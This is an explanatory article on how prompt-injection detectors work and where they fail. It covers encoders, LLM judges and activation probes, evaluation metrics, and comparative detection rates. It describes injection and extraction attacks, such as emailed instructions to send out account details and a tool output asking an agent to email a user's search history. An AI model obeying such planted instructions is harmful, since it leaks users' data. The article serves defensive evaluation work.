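# What Prompt-Injection Detectors Catch and Miss Across the Risks of LLM Applications

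## How a prompt-injection detector works

A prompt-injection detector is a classifier that reads text before a large language model does and labels it either harmless or an injection. An injection is text that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. Injections work because language models receive instructions and the material to work on as one sequence of text, with no dependable way to tell which parts they should obey. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks through outside content to this mixing of data and instructions. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, ranked prompt injection first on its list for LLM applications in August 2026, for the third year running according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

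An LLM application is a language model together with the software around it. For example, a broadband company might put a customer-service chat assistant on its website. The company writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that customers do not see, covering the refund rules and the topics to avoid. The model can also call two tools, one that searches the support mailbox and one that looks up account records. Whatever a tool returns, called the tool output, is added to the text the model reads. When a customer asks why her bill went up, the model may read the system prompt, her question, an account record and three old emails that anyone could have written before it answers.

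### What can go wrong

A prompt injection is direct when the user enters it, as when a customer tells the assistant to disregard the refund rules and gets a refund. It is indirect when it arrives in outside content. For example, an attacker who has never used the chat emails the company an instruction to pass on account details, and the assistant later reads the email while answering a customer's question. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Prompt Injection* explains that web pages, documents and support tickets can also contain injections. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the application's own user.

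A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its safety training or policy forbids. A harmful request asks for such content outright. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* counts jailbreaking as a form of injection, while Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* distinguishes injections, which exploit untrusted data in the model's context, from jailbreaks, which target the model's built-in safety features. Meta's distinction is more useful for judging detectors, since an assistant that grants a forbidden refund breaks the company's rules without producing anything a safety policy prohibits.

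System-prompt extraction is an attempt to make the model reveal its hidden instructions, which some companies treat as trade secrets. The 2026 OWASP list widens the idea to "hidden context exposure", which, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, covers any behind-the-scenes text that an attacker can read back. Personal data leaks when the model discloses information about a person to someone who should not have it. The data may come from the model's training material or from records in its context. This can happen without an attack, for example if the assistant quotes the wrong customer's address.

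Hallucination is a false or unsupported claim stated confidently, such as a 60-day refund period that appears nowhere in the company's policy. Bias is a systematic and unjustified difference in how the application treats groups of people, such as giving customers with foreign-sounding names curter replies to the same complaint. Injection can cause several of these failures, but leakage, hallucination and bias also occur without it. They appear in the application's answer, which a detector that reads only the input does not examine.

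### From text to verdict

Suppose the mailbox search returns an email of 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an injected instruction near the end. Many detectors can read only 512 tokens at a time. Meta advises operators of Prompt Guard 2, its pair of openly available detectors, to split longer texts and scan the segments in parallel. This splits the email into two segments of 512 tokens and one of 176.

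For each segment the detector computes two numbers, z<sub>m</sub> for "malicious" and z<sub>b</sub> for "benign", and a standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = e<sup>z<sub>m</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>m</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>b</sub></sup>)

In the sample code on Meta's developer page for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a simple greeting scores 0.001 and a direct order to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000. The segment scores must then be combined into one score for the email. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a comparison of fifteen detectors, used the highest segment score. If the three segments score 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, the email scores 0.97. Averaging would give 0.33, so the harmless text would mask the injection. But taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer documents, because each additional segment is another chance for one. If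 a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, each independently, it would flag nearly 10% of harmless documents ten segments long. The real figure would probably be lower, because segments of the same document resemble each other.

Not every detector splits long texts. Liu ran each detector as its documentation prescribes, which meant cutting texts off at 512 tokens for PIGuard and the ProtectAI models, two widely used families. Such a detector would not process the last 688 tokens of the example email unless the operator added splitting. Sheltron, a newer and smaller detector, uses overlapping windows. Its model card, *Prompt Guard 68M*, specifies windows of 1,024 tokens that start every 768 tokens. Neighbouring windows share 256 tokens, so a short instruction that crosses a window boundary still appears whole in one of them.

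The detector then compares the score with a threshold and flags the text if the score is higher. The default threshold is usually 0.5, which for a two-label classifier means choosing the label with the higher score. Raising the threshold results in fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

Text that scores below the threshold goes on to the model unchanged. What happens to flagged text depends on where the detector is placed. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a gateway in front of the model, where blocked text never reaches the model. In an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, the detector sits between the tools and the model and screens every tool output. Liu explains that the software then either drops the flagged output or stops the task and asks a human, and either way the user loses the task if the output was harmless. For example, the customer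 with the puzzling bill gets no answer because one of her old emails looked suspicious.

The gateway detector that Shire and Kim describe judges one string, keeps nothing from earlier requests and receives no information about what the model does afterward. A pass therefore means only that the string did not look like an attack. It does not show whether the assistant should be allowed to send an account record to an outside address, so Sheltron's developers tell operators to enforce permissions where the application acts.

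### Four designs

The simplest detector is a list of hand-written rules. Shire and Kim built one as a lower bound for comparison, using keywords and regular expressions (search patterns for text) in four groups: phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, triggers for role-play, and signs of encoded text. A single match flags the input, so there is no score and no threshold to adjust. Rules run in negligible time on any computer, and an engineer can see at once why a text was blocked. But rules match characters without interpreting their meaning, so an email from a customer who quotes a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine can be flagged as readily as the message itself.

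Most detectors available for download are fine-tuned encoder classifiers. An encoder is a fairly small language model that converts a whole passage into numbers and, unlike a chatbot, doesn't generate text. Developers start with an encoder already trained on general language, often one from Microsoft's DeBERTa family, and train it further on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. Shire and Kim, for example, trained a DeBERTa model in three passes over about 27,000 labelled texts on a single graphics processor. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta mixed ordinary web text and user prompts with known injections and jailbreaks, synthetic injections, and attacks that testers had used against earlier versions. PIGuard's developers designed its training to counter the tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks.

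The classifier learns what to flag from labels its developers define. Meta's detectors classify a text as malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, even if the content is harmless or the attempt would fail. An earlier version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. Most encoders receive only the text, without the user's request or any indication of whether the passage came from the user or from a stranger's email, although Sheltron accepts a marker for the source.

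Encoders are small, fast and inexpensive to run. Liu counts 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in both ProtectAI's second version and PIGuard. The two Prompt Guard 2 models have 279 million and 71 million; the 86M and 22M in their names refer only to the core network. Meta measured how long each takes to classify 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor: 92.4 milliseconds for the larger model and 19.3 for the smaller. The larger model would take a little over a quarter of a second to classify the example email if it processed the three segments one after another. The hosting company Groq lists a price of $0.04 per million input tokens on its page *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, so screening about 20,000 such emails would cost a dollar.

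An LLM judge is a general language model that an operator prompts to do the classifying. Liu gave two such models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Most encoders don't see the user's request, which can change how an output should be classified. An email asking for a copy of an invoice is routine if the customer has just requested that invoice, but odd if she asked about her router. The verdict also depends on the question in the prompt, so a judge told to look for unwanted actions may let through text that only distorts the answer. With 7 or 8 billion parameters, around forty times as many as PIGuard, a judge also needs much more compute, and it has to run once for every tool output.

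An operator with access to a judge's word probabilities can set a threshold as with any other detector. Liu obtained a continuous score by taking the probability the model gave to "Yes" as its first word and dividing it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, says that judges cannot be smoothly thresholded because each wording of the prompt fixes one balance between misses and false alarms. This is true when the operator receives only the written answer.

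A probe works on the model's internal activations, the numbers a language model computes at each of its layers as it reads. Fomin took the activations from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message, a long list of numbers h, and trained a simple classifier on them:

s = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one learned weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A probe can use whatever the model has read up to that point, including the descriptions of its tools, which Prompt Guard 2 cannot take as input. If the probe uses the application's own model, it adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. However, a probe screens the suspicious email later than an encoder would, after the model has already read it, so it can only stop the model from answering or acting.

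Companies that rent a closed model through an online interface do not get its activations, which probes need. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside the closed one and probing that, though this again requires running a second model. As an alternative, Fomin suggests using probes during development and then training an ordinary text classifier to imitate them.

### Counting hits and errors

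A tester evaluates any detector by running it on texts whose true labels are known and counting the outcomes. The counts below are from an invented test of 100 attacks and 900 harmless texts.

| | Attacks | Harmless texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Passed | 20 | 882 | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a detector flags 80 of 100 attacks and 18 of 900 harmless texts, its detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags, or 80%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, or 2%. Its precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks, which is 80 of 98, or about 82%. Only precision depends on how common attacks are among the texts, and it falls when they are rare.

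F1 combines precision and detection rate in a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

With these counts, F1 is 0.81. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 does not count the 882 harmless texts that passed correctly. Accuracy does, which makes it a poor guide. The detector above is right 96% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would still be right 90% of the time.

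These figures all describe the detector at one threshold, while the area under the curve (AUC) covers every threshold. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, the detection rate and the false-positive rate both rise from 0% to 100%, and plotting one against the other traces a curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every harmless text gets 1. Shire and Kim caution that AUC weights all parts of the curve equally, including those where the detector would block a third of legitimate mail and no company would run it. Liu and Meta therefore also report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set so that one harmless text in a hundred is flagged.

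## What a detector would have to see to recognise each risk

Detection rates and false-positive rates are meaningful only if every test text has a true label. A tester can usually label an attack by reading the text. Fomin sorts malicious inputs into four families (harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract hidden information), and an annotator can look for all four without knowing how the model replied. But when a customer asks the broadband company's assistant which address it has for her, the assistant may reply with her address or a stranger's, and nobody could tell which from her question.

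### The argument for a limit

The first premise is that an input detector computes a verdict d(x) from the input text x alone, which is true of the gateway that Shire and Kim tested.

The second premise is that some failures depend on more than x. Let h(x, y, c) equal 1 if a case is a failure and 0 if it is not. Here y is the model's answer, and c stands for everything else that matters: the source documents, what the user may see, what she asked for, and how the assistant answered other people. Now take two cases that begin with the same text and end differently:

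h(x, y<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>1</sub>) = 1

h(x, y<sub>2</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>) = 0

The detector returns d(x) in both cases. If it flags the text, it blocks the case that would have gone well, and if it passes the text, it misses the failure. Better training data would not change this, because the detector's input is the same in both cases. Randomness would not help either, since a detector that flipped a coin would flag both cases equally often.

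If the questions that led to failures in a test are the same mix as those that didn't, the detector flags the same share of both groups at any threshold. Its detection rate then equals its false-positive rate, and its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

The argument doesn't apply equally to every risk. Meta's label for explicit override attempts depends only on x, so the second premise is false for this kind of injection, and a perfect detector of it is possible in principle. When a real detector misses one of these attempts, the cause is a weakness in the classifier that a better classifier could remove.

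### Three harmless messages

Suppose a customer named Sarah Khan asks where the company will send her new router. The assistant looks up her account by name, but the company has two customers with that name. If the tool returns the wrong record, she reads a stranger's address, and the company has leaked personal data without anyone attacking it.

The detector gives a user's question the same score whether the tool returns her own record or someone else's. Screening the tool output doesn't help, because each record is just a name, a street and a postcode. A filter that looks for addresses in the answer would flag both the correct reply and the wrong one. The software can tell them apart only by comparing the account number on the record with the logged-in user's account number. A lookup tool can do that exactly, without a classifier.

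Wiz, a cloud security company, describes the same gap in assistants that search a document store. The search returns the passages most similar to the question and has no built-in check on which user may read which document. OWASP gives such failures their own entry, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". Respan, a company that sells testing software for AI agents, notes that many of them occur when the retrieved text contains no instructions. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) warns that a model can also correctly infer personal details by combining scattered sources, so it may leak a sensitive fact that appears in none of the texts a detector screened.

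In the second case, a customer asks how long she has to cancel for a refund. The company's policy, which the software has placed in the model's context, gives her 14 days. The assistant tells her 14 days on Monday and 60 days on Tuesday. This can happen because language models usually choose each word partly at random. NIST regards such errors as a natural result of how the models work, since they predict likely text, which is sometimes false.

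This case is harder for a detector than the misdirected address. Even a detector that read the question, the policy and the whole account record would receive identical text on both days. A checker has to compare the answer with the policy. Wrong answers can be expensive. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* cites Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit after its chatbot gave travellers false information.

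In the third case, two customers send the same complaint about a week of outages, one signed Emily Clarke and the other Oluwaseun Adeyemi. Clarke gets an apology and a £20 credit, while Adeyemi gets only an apology. These inputs do differ, but only in the name, and a detector that reacted to the name would itself treat the two customers differently.

Neither reply looks wrong on its own. Comparing the two can't show that the name mattered, because an assistant that gave the credit to a random half of complainants would also treat two identical complaints differently half the time. A tester needs many such pairs to tell a pattern from chance. Someone also has to decide which differences count as harm. NIST acknowledges that people disagree about the right baseline for comparing groups, and it concentrates on examples where a person ends up worse off than they would be without an AI system.

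### Evidence for each risk

The table below lists what a person or program would need to see to confirm each failure or attempt. "Output" includes an agent's tool calls as well as its written answer. "Source text" means any text the output must match or must not reveal, such as the refund policy or the system prompt.

| Risk | Input | Output | Source text | Permissions | User's task | Many outputs |
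|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit attempt to override instructions | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Injection worded like an ordinary request | Yes | – | – | Sometimes | Yes | – |
| Jailbreak attempt | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Forbidden content in an answer | Sometimes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Hidden instructions revealed | – | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | – | – |
| Personal data leaked | – | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | – | – |
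| Hallucination | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Biased treatment | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |

A detector sometimes needs the source text to recognise a leak, because the assistant may have made up the address it gave, which would be a hallucination rather than a leak of a real person's data. Recognising a hallucination sometimes requires the input, because NIST also counts answers that stray from the prompt or contradict what the model said earlier in the conversation.

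The output column covers more than the model's final answer. According to Respan, the 2026 OWASP entry on disclosure lists tool-call arguments, logs, the model's written reasoning and response time as ways data can leak. A filter that reads only the final answer would therefore miss some leaks even if it had a complete list of permissions.

### Predicting a failure and observing one

A classifier can still use inputs to predict bad outputs, and its predictions don't need to be certain to be useful. NIST says false content is a particular concern with open-ended prompts for long answers and with subjects that need expert knowledge. Infosecurity Magazine lists ambiguous prompts among the causes of misinformation. A company could record which questions led to wrong answers and train a classifier to recognise similar ones.

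The objection is correct, and the argument for a limit allows for it. What the argument rules out is doing better than the probability of failure given the input:

r(x) = P(h = 1 | x)

No score computed from x can rank cases better than r(x) does, and r(x) is the same for every case with the same text. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 20% of the 100 open-ended ones wrong and 1% of the 900 simple ones, for a total of 20 + 9 = 29 wrong answers. If the classifier can only tell these two kinds of question apart, and it flags every open-ended one, it catches 20 of the 29 wrong answers (69%) but also flags 80 of the 971 correct ones (about 8%). It can't separate the 20 from the 80, and it can catch the other nine only by flagging every question.

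Whether that is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. Sending the 100 flagged questions to a slower model or a human agent might be worth the money. Refusing to answer them would stop 20 wrong answers but deprive 80 customers of correct ones. To correct the wrong answers afterwards, the company would have to read all 100 to find the 20.

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. An input classifier can help estimate the likelihood, but observing that the event has occurred requires the evidence in the table. The likelihood nearly determines whether the event occurs only when r(x) is near 0 or 1, as with a request that a particular model always refuses.

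An injection detector doesn't estimate the chance of a leak unless someone has trained it on such outcomes. A score of 0.01 for Sarah Khan's question means that the question doesn't resemble an injection, not that the chance of a leak is 1%. That chance depends on the lookup tool, and the company could reduce it by making the tool search by account number, even if customers kept asking the same questions.

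The limit also applies to probes that read a model's activations before the reply starts, as Fomin's do. At that point, for a given model, the activations depend only on the text it has read so far. They could carry traces of uncertainty or confusion, and the probe's x includes the whole context, so it may estimate r(x) better than a small encoder can. But it can't distinguish between different replies the model might give to the same x. A probe that ran during the reply would see part of the output, so the first premise would no longer apply to it.

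Attempt and outcome can also differ for injections. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the detector lets it through. They leave open whether the model would then obey, since that depends on the model and the application. A correct flag therefore shows that someone attempted an injection, but not how much harm the detector prevented, which could be none if the model would have ignored the instruction.

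### Where the risks overlap

Some failures belong to two categories. If the assistant obeys an attacker's emailed instruction to pass on account details, the result is a leak caused by an injection. A detector that blocks the email prevents the leak, so injection detectors do give some privacy protection.

The share of leaks a detector can prevent depends on how many start with an injection. If 30% of an application's leaks started that way and the detector caught 80% of those injections, it would prevent 24% of the leaks, provided the attackers didn't try again with other wording. It wouldn't prevent the mix-up between the two Sarah Khans, which didn't start with an injection. A permission check on the output would catch both kinds of leak, though it wouldn't reveal that the company was under attack. Because an injection is a cause and a leak is a result, a tester who records only causes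 will classify the same incident differently from one who records only results.

A leak can result from one injection and also contribute to later ones. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the list, explains that leaked hidden instructions help an attacker aim later injections, and that leaked tool descriptions expose more for an attacker to misuse. A leak that a detector could not have observed may therefore make later injections harder to detect.

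A planted document is harder to detect. If someone with access to the company's help pages changes the refund period from 14 days to 60, the assistant may repeat the false figure accurately. The altered sentence contains no instruction and has the same form as the true one, so a classifier trained to find instructions has nothing to flag. A groundedness check, which tests whether the supplied source text supports every claim in the answer, would also miss the change because the source does support the claim. To catch it, the company would need to know who changed the page or keep an authoritative copy to compare it with.

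If the same page told the assistant to offer everyone 60 days, it would be an indirect injection. The customer would get the same wrong answer, but a detector would now have a command to flag. The detector's chance of catching the problem depends on whether the attacker wrote a statement or a command.

The last kind of hard case arises within prompt injection itself, the risk the detector is built to catch. An email in the support mailbox asks the company to send three invoices to an accountant. If the customer who wrote it asks the assistant to deal with the request she emailed yesterday, the assistant should follow the instruction. If a different customer asks about her bill and the mailbox search returns the same email, following it would send someone's invoices out for no reason. The correct label depends on both the email x and the user's task t, so a detector that computes d(x) from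 the email alone must be wrong in one of the two situations.

Fomin gives an example of this type from InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks on tool-using agents. A product lookup returns a description containing a polite request to get the user's search history and email it to a third party. The same sentence would be an ordinary request if the user had typed it.

An operator can give the detector more evidence, such as the user's request, the origin of the text or the descriptions of the agent's tools. Each addition changes the first premise, for example from d(x) to d(x, t), and removes some of the ambiguity. But a judge given the customer's request still can't verify that the email came from her, because that requires authentication. Meta's narrow label avoids the ambiguity but excludes many injections worded as ordinary requests.

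### How OWASP and NIST divide the risks

Companies are most likely to meet two classifications, the OWASP list and NIST's generative AI profile. Neither sorts risks by the evidence needed to recognise them. OWASP ranks ten security risks for applications. NIST's profile, from July 2024, describes twelve risks without ranking them and extends well beyond security to environmental damage and intellectual property. The table shows where each classification puts the failures discussed here.

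| Failure | OWASP list, 2026 | NIST profile, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt Injection | Information Security |
| Jailbreak | Prompt Injection (as of the 2025 edition) | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Personal data leaked | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Data Privacy |
| Hidden instructions revealed | Hidden Context Exposure | No category of its own |
| Hallucination | Misinformation | Confabulation |
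| False document planted for retrieval | Data and Model Poisoning | No clear place |
| Biased treatment | No entry of its own | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |

NIST comes closer than OWASP to Meta's distinction between jailbreaks and injections. It lists jailbreaks under the harmful content they produce and injections under attacks on the system. NIST also acknowledges that its categories overlap. A footnote groups them more broadly into technical faults, misuse by people and effects on society, with data privacy in all three. The wrong Sarah Khan's address would be a technical fault, and the address that an attacker extracted by email would be misuse.

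OWASP's scheme fits the planted document better than NIST's does. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on poisoning covers data at any stage, including data that the application retrieves while running. NIST describes poisoning as tampering with a training dataset, and indirect injection as placing prompts in data that an application is likely to retrieve. An altered refund period on a help page fits neither description, because it is neither training data nor a prompt.

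They differ most on bias. None of the ten OWASP entries listed by SC Media is about bias, although Infosecurity Magazine mentions biased content as a possible result of an injection, and OWASP treats biased training data as a source of misinformation. A company that used only the OWASP list could address every entry without ever comparing how its assistant treats people named Clarke and Adeyemi.

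OWASP's list for LLM applications treats the model as a component. Invicti explains that a separate OWASP list covers models that act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. The broadband assistant has two tools, so both lists apply to it. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's. The map helps an auditor find the right heading, but a detector listed as a control for prompt injection does not control everything an injection can cause.

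The 2026 ranking also provides some evidence about which failures are common, because OWASP for the first time checked its members' votes against a record of real incidents. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and that the votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. By incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top by incident count.

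OWASP says few successful injections reach a public database because companies work hard to stop them. That may be right, but the counts can't confirm it, because injections that go unnoticed would also keep the number low. A customer can easily notice that an assistant promised her the wrong refund, while an injection hidden in an email may leak data without anyone finding out. Either way, the record contains many failures that a company could have recognised only by checking the model's answer against a reliable source.

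## Detection rates for different kinds of attack

In tests, a detector can catch nearly every attack of one kind and miss most attacks of another, even though harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and extraction attempts all leave evidence in the input that a detector could in principle catch. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, ran six detectors on about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious, and reported the detection rate for each kind of attack.

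Two of the six detectors come from Meta: the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and LlamaGuard 3, a guard model (a classifier trained to label prompts or responses under several kinds of harm). ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2 are encoders fine-tuned on prompt injections. The LLM judge is Llama-3.1-8B with an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the probe takes the same model's activations as input. Fomin retrained the probe for each dataset with that dataset left out, so its training data never included texts from the source it was tested on.

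The table gives the percentage of texts that each detector flagged, with the probe at a threshold of 0.5. A dash means Fomin gives no score.

| Kind of text | Prompt Guard 2 | LlamaGuard | LLM judge | Probe | ProtectAI v2 | Deepset v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 96.6 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 66.7 | 8.0 | over 99.9 |
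| Attacks on agents | – | – | 21.5 | 99.2 | – | – |
| Extraction attempts | 100.0 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mixed datasets | 54.5 | 38.8 | 73.8 | 83.3 | – | – |
| Harmless texts | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 82.4 |

LlamaGuard flags almost every harmful request but only about a quarter of the indirect injections. ProtectAI v2 flags nearly three quarters of the jailbreaks but no harmful requests. Deepset v2 appears to catch everything, but it also flags 82.4% of harmless texts, so it would block most messages from the broadband company's customers.

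Comparing detectors along the other rows is unfair because their false-positive rates, shown in the bottom row, differ. Fomin also adjusted the probe's threshold to match the false-positive rate of each of three other detectors. At LlamaGuard's rate of 3.0%, the probe catches 60.4% of indirect injections, more than twice as many as LlamaGuard, but only 63.9% of harmful requests. At Prompt Guard 2's rate of 0.4%, the probe catches 20.5% of indirect injections and 20.4% of jailbreaks, well below Prompt Guard 2 on both. These figures contradict the claim in Fomin's introduction that probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections at equal false-positive rates.

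The judge's 7.1% detection rate on indirect injections reflects its instructions as well as the model. Fomin tried four prompts on a smaller set of about 10,000 texts. The judge caught 11.0% of indirect injections with the original prompt, 23.5% with one that named indirect injection, and 46.0% with one that included three worked examples. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised the rate to 93.0%, but the judge then flagged 18.9% of harmless texts overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A stronger model may avoid this trade-off. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports miss and false-alarm rates both below 1% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, although its developers ran the test themselves and used a different benchmark.

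### What the categories contain

The harmful requests come from two public datasets, AdvBench (520 texts) and HarmBench (400 texts). The probe catches 90.8% of the AdvBench texts and 42.8% of the HarmBench texts, so its overall detection rate of 69.7% for the category depends heavily on how many texts each dataset contributes.

WildJailbreak supplies 2,210 of the texts in the jailbreak category, about 90% of them malicious. The other 1,034 are multilingual attacks from a dataset that its creator named "prompt_injections". The indirect injections come from BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, and from LLMail, a set of emails from a Microsoft hacking challenge. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) also uses LLMail but classifies it as extraction. Two tests can therefore report different rates for "extraction" only because they used different attacks.

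Fomin's extraction category is the narrowest. All 10,114 texts come from Mosscap and Gandalf, two collections of attempts to get a password out of a model, and all include the same system prompt, which contains the password and an instruction not to reveal it. Fomin joined each conversation into a single text before giving it to Prompt Guard 2, so the detector's input always included that system prompt.

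This makes the score of 100% hard to interpret. If the system prompt alone triggered the detector, it would flag all 10,114 texts whatever the user had written. ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2 also score exactly 100% here, which fits that explanation. But all three detectors may also be good at recognising password attacks. Pairing the system prompt with harmless questions would help show which explanation is right, but the category contains only attacks. Either way, the score is weak evidence of how well Prompt Guard 2 would protect the broadband assistant, whose system prompt contains refund rules and no password.

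### Why two detectors have no score for attacks on agents

The attacks on agents are the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, each with the attacker's instruction in a tool output. Fomin did not score Prompt Guard 2 on these cases because the detector cannot process descriptions of an agent's tools. LlamaGuard requires messages to alternate between user and assistant, which leaves no place for a tool's reply. Fomin calls both problems limits of the detectors' architecture.

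That is true of the format, but Prompt Guard 2 can still be tested. Fomin rewrote the tool information as readable text inside the user's message for the judge, and flattened whole conversations into plain text with speaker labels for ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2. A tester could do the same for Prompt Guard 2, or give it only the tool output, as an operator would when placing it between the tools and the model. Meta's own *LlamaFirewall* (2025) evaluates Prompt Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter injections while carrying out tasks.

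The missing scores are therefore neither zeros nor evidence that the two detectors are useless for agents.

### What an average hides

A single detection rate for several kinds of attack is a weighted average:

D = w<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>

Here d<sub>1</sub> is the detection rate for the first kind of attack, w<sub>1</sub> is that kind's share of all attacks, and the shares add up to 1. If harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections and extraction attempts each make up a quarter of attacks, Prompt Guard 2 scores (36.7 + 48.5 + 37.3 + 100) / 4 = 55.6%. The next table uses the same detection rates and varies only the shares. In its last three rows, one kind makes up 70% of attacks and each of the others 10%.

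| Mix of attacks | Prompt Guard 2 | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 55.6% | 42.2% |
| 70% indirect injections | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| 70% extraction attempts | 82.3% | 26.0% |
| 70% harmful requests | 44.3% | 75.3% |

With the same detectors and a different mix of attacks in each row, Prompt Guard 2's highest average is nearly twice its lowest, and LlamaGuard scores higher than Prompt Guard 2 when most attacks are harmful requests. A vendor could honestly report any of these figures by choosing what to put in the test set.

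The doubt about extraction also applies to the averages. If Prompt Guard 2 caught half of extraction attempts instead of all of them, its average would fall from 82.3% to 47.3%.

For this reason a buyer needs to know a detector's coverage, meaning its detection rate for each kind of attack at one stated false-positive rate. The broadband company can then weight those rates itself. Anyone can email its support mailbox, so it might give the most weight to indirect injections, for which the detection rate is 37.3%. Its weights would still be guesses, because the company can't count attacks it doesn't notice and attackers may switch to whatever works.

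Other tests also show that detection rates depend on the mix of attacks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 detectors by researchers with no ties to a vendor, tested Qwen3Guard, an openly available guard model, on plain harmful requests. In its strict mode, the model flagged 94.9% of them and no harmless texts. Faulkner and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard on thirteen datasets that also included jailbreaks, extraction attempts and four sets of indirect injections, and it missed 46% of attacks on average. The two tests may have used different settings, but a model built to recognise harmful content would probably do worse on emails that merely ask an assistant to forward a file.

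### When a miss falls outside a detector's purpose

ProtectAI v2 missed every harmful request in Fomin's test. Whether that counts against the detector depends on what it was supposed to do.

One answer is that the buyer is wrong to expect an injection detector to block direct requests for harmful content. Someone who asks a chatbot directly for dangerous information isn't trying to override its instructions, so an injection detector that passes the request has classified it correctly. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) builds a detector whose attack class excludes unsafe texts that make no attempt to take control of the model. Corll argues that this improves the classifier, because it can learn how attacks on instructions work without also having to learn which subjects are forbidden. Microsoft likewise presents its injection detector, Prompt Shields, as one of several content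 filters in its Azure service. A company that turns on only Prompt Shields has little reason to expect it to block hate speech.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested content filters on conversations that break rules based on the EU AI Act. Azure Content Safety flagged 0.1% of them, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails flagged 30.7%. These figures don't measure how well the products detect injections, but a company that bought either one to comply with the Act would have misjudged what it covers.

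Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) argue in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that detecting misuse is one general task, because people can ask a general-purpose chatbot for anything, including kinds of harm nobody has listed in advance. On this view, a detector should recognise a harmful request whether or not it is disguised. They tested detectors on direct requests in eleven categories of harm. LLM Guard, which ProtectAI maintains, caught none in nine categories and 3.3% in each of the other two. Meta's Prompt Guard caught none in six categories and at most 20% in the other five. GPT-4, given a simple instruction to classify the text as harmful or not, caught at least 70% in every category except requests for expert advice, where it caught 30%.

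The first answer is a fairer way to judge the detector, provided its developer has clearly stated what it is for. But it does not make the application any safer, because a harmful request that passes the detector reaches the model whether or not the detector was meant to catch it. The application's operator therefore has to count every miss when judging the application, even if only some of them are reasons to choose another detector.

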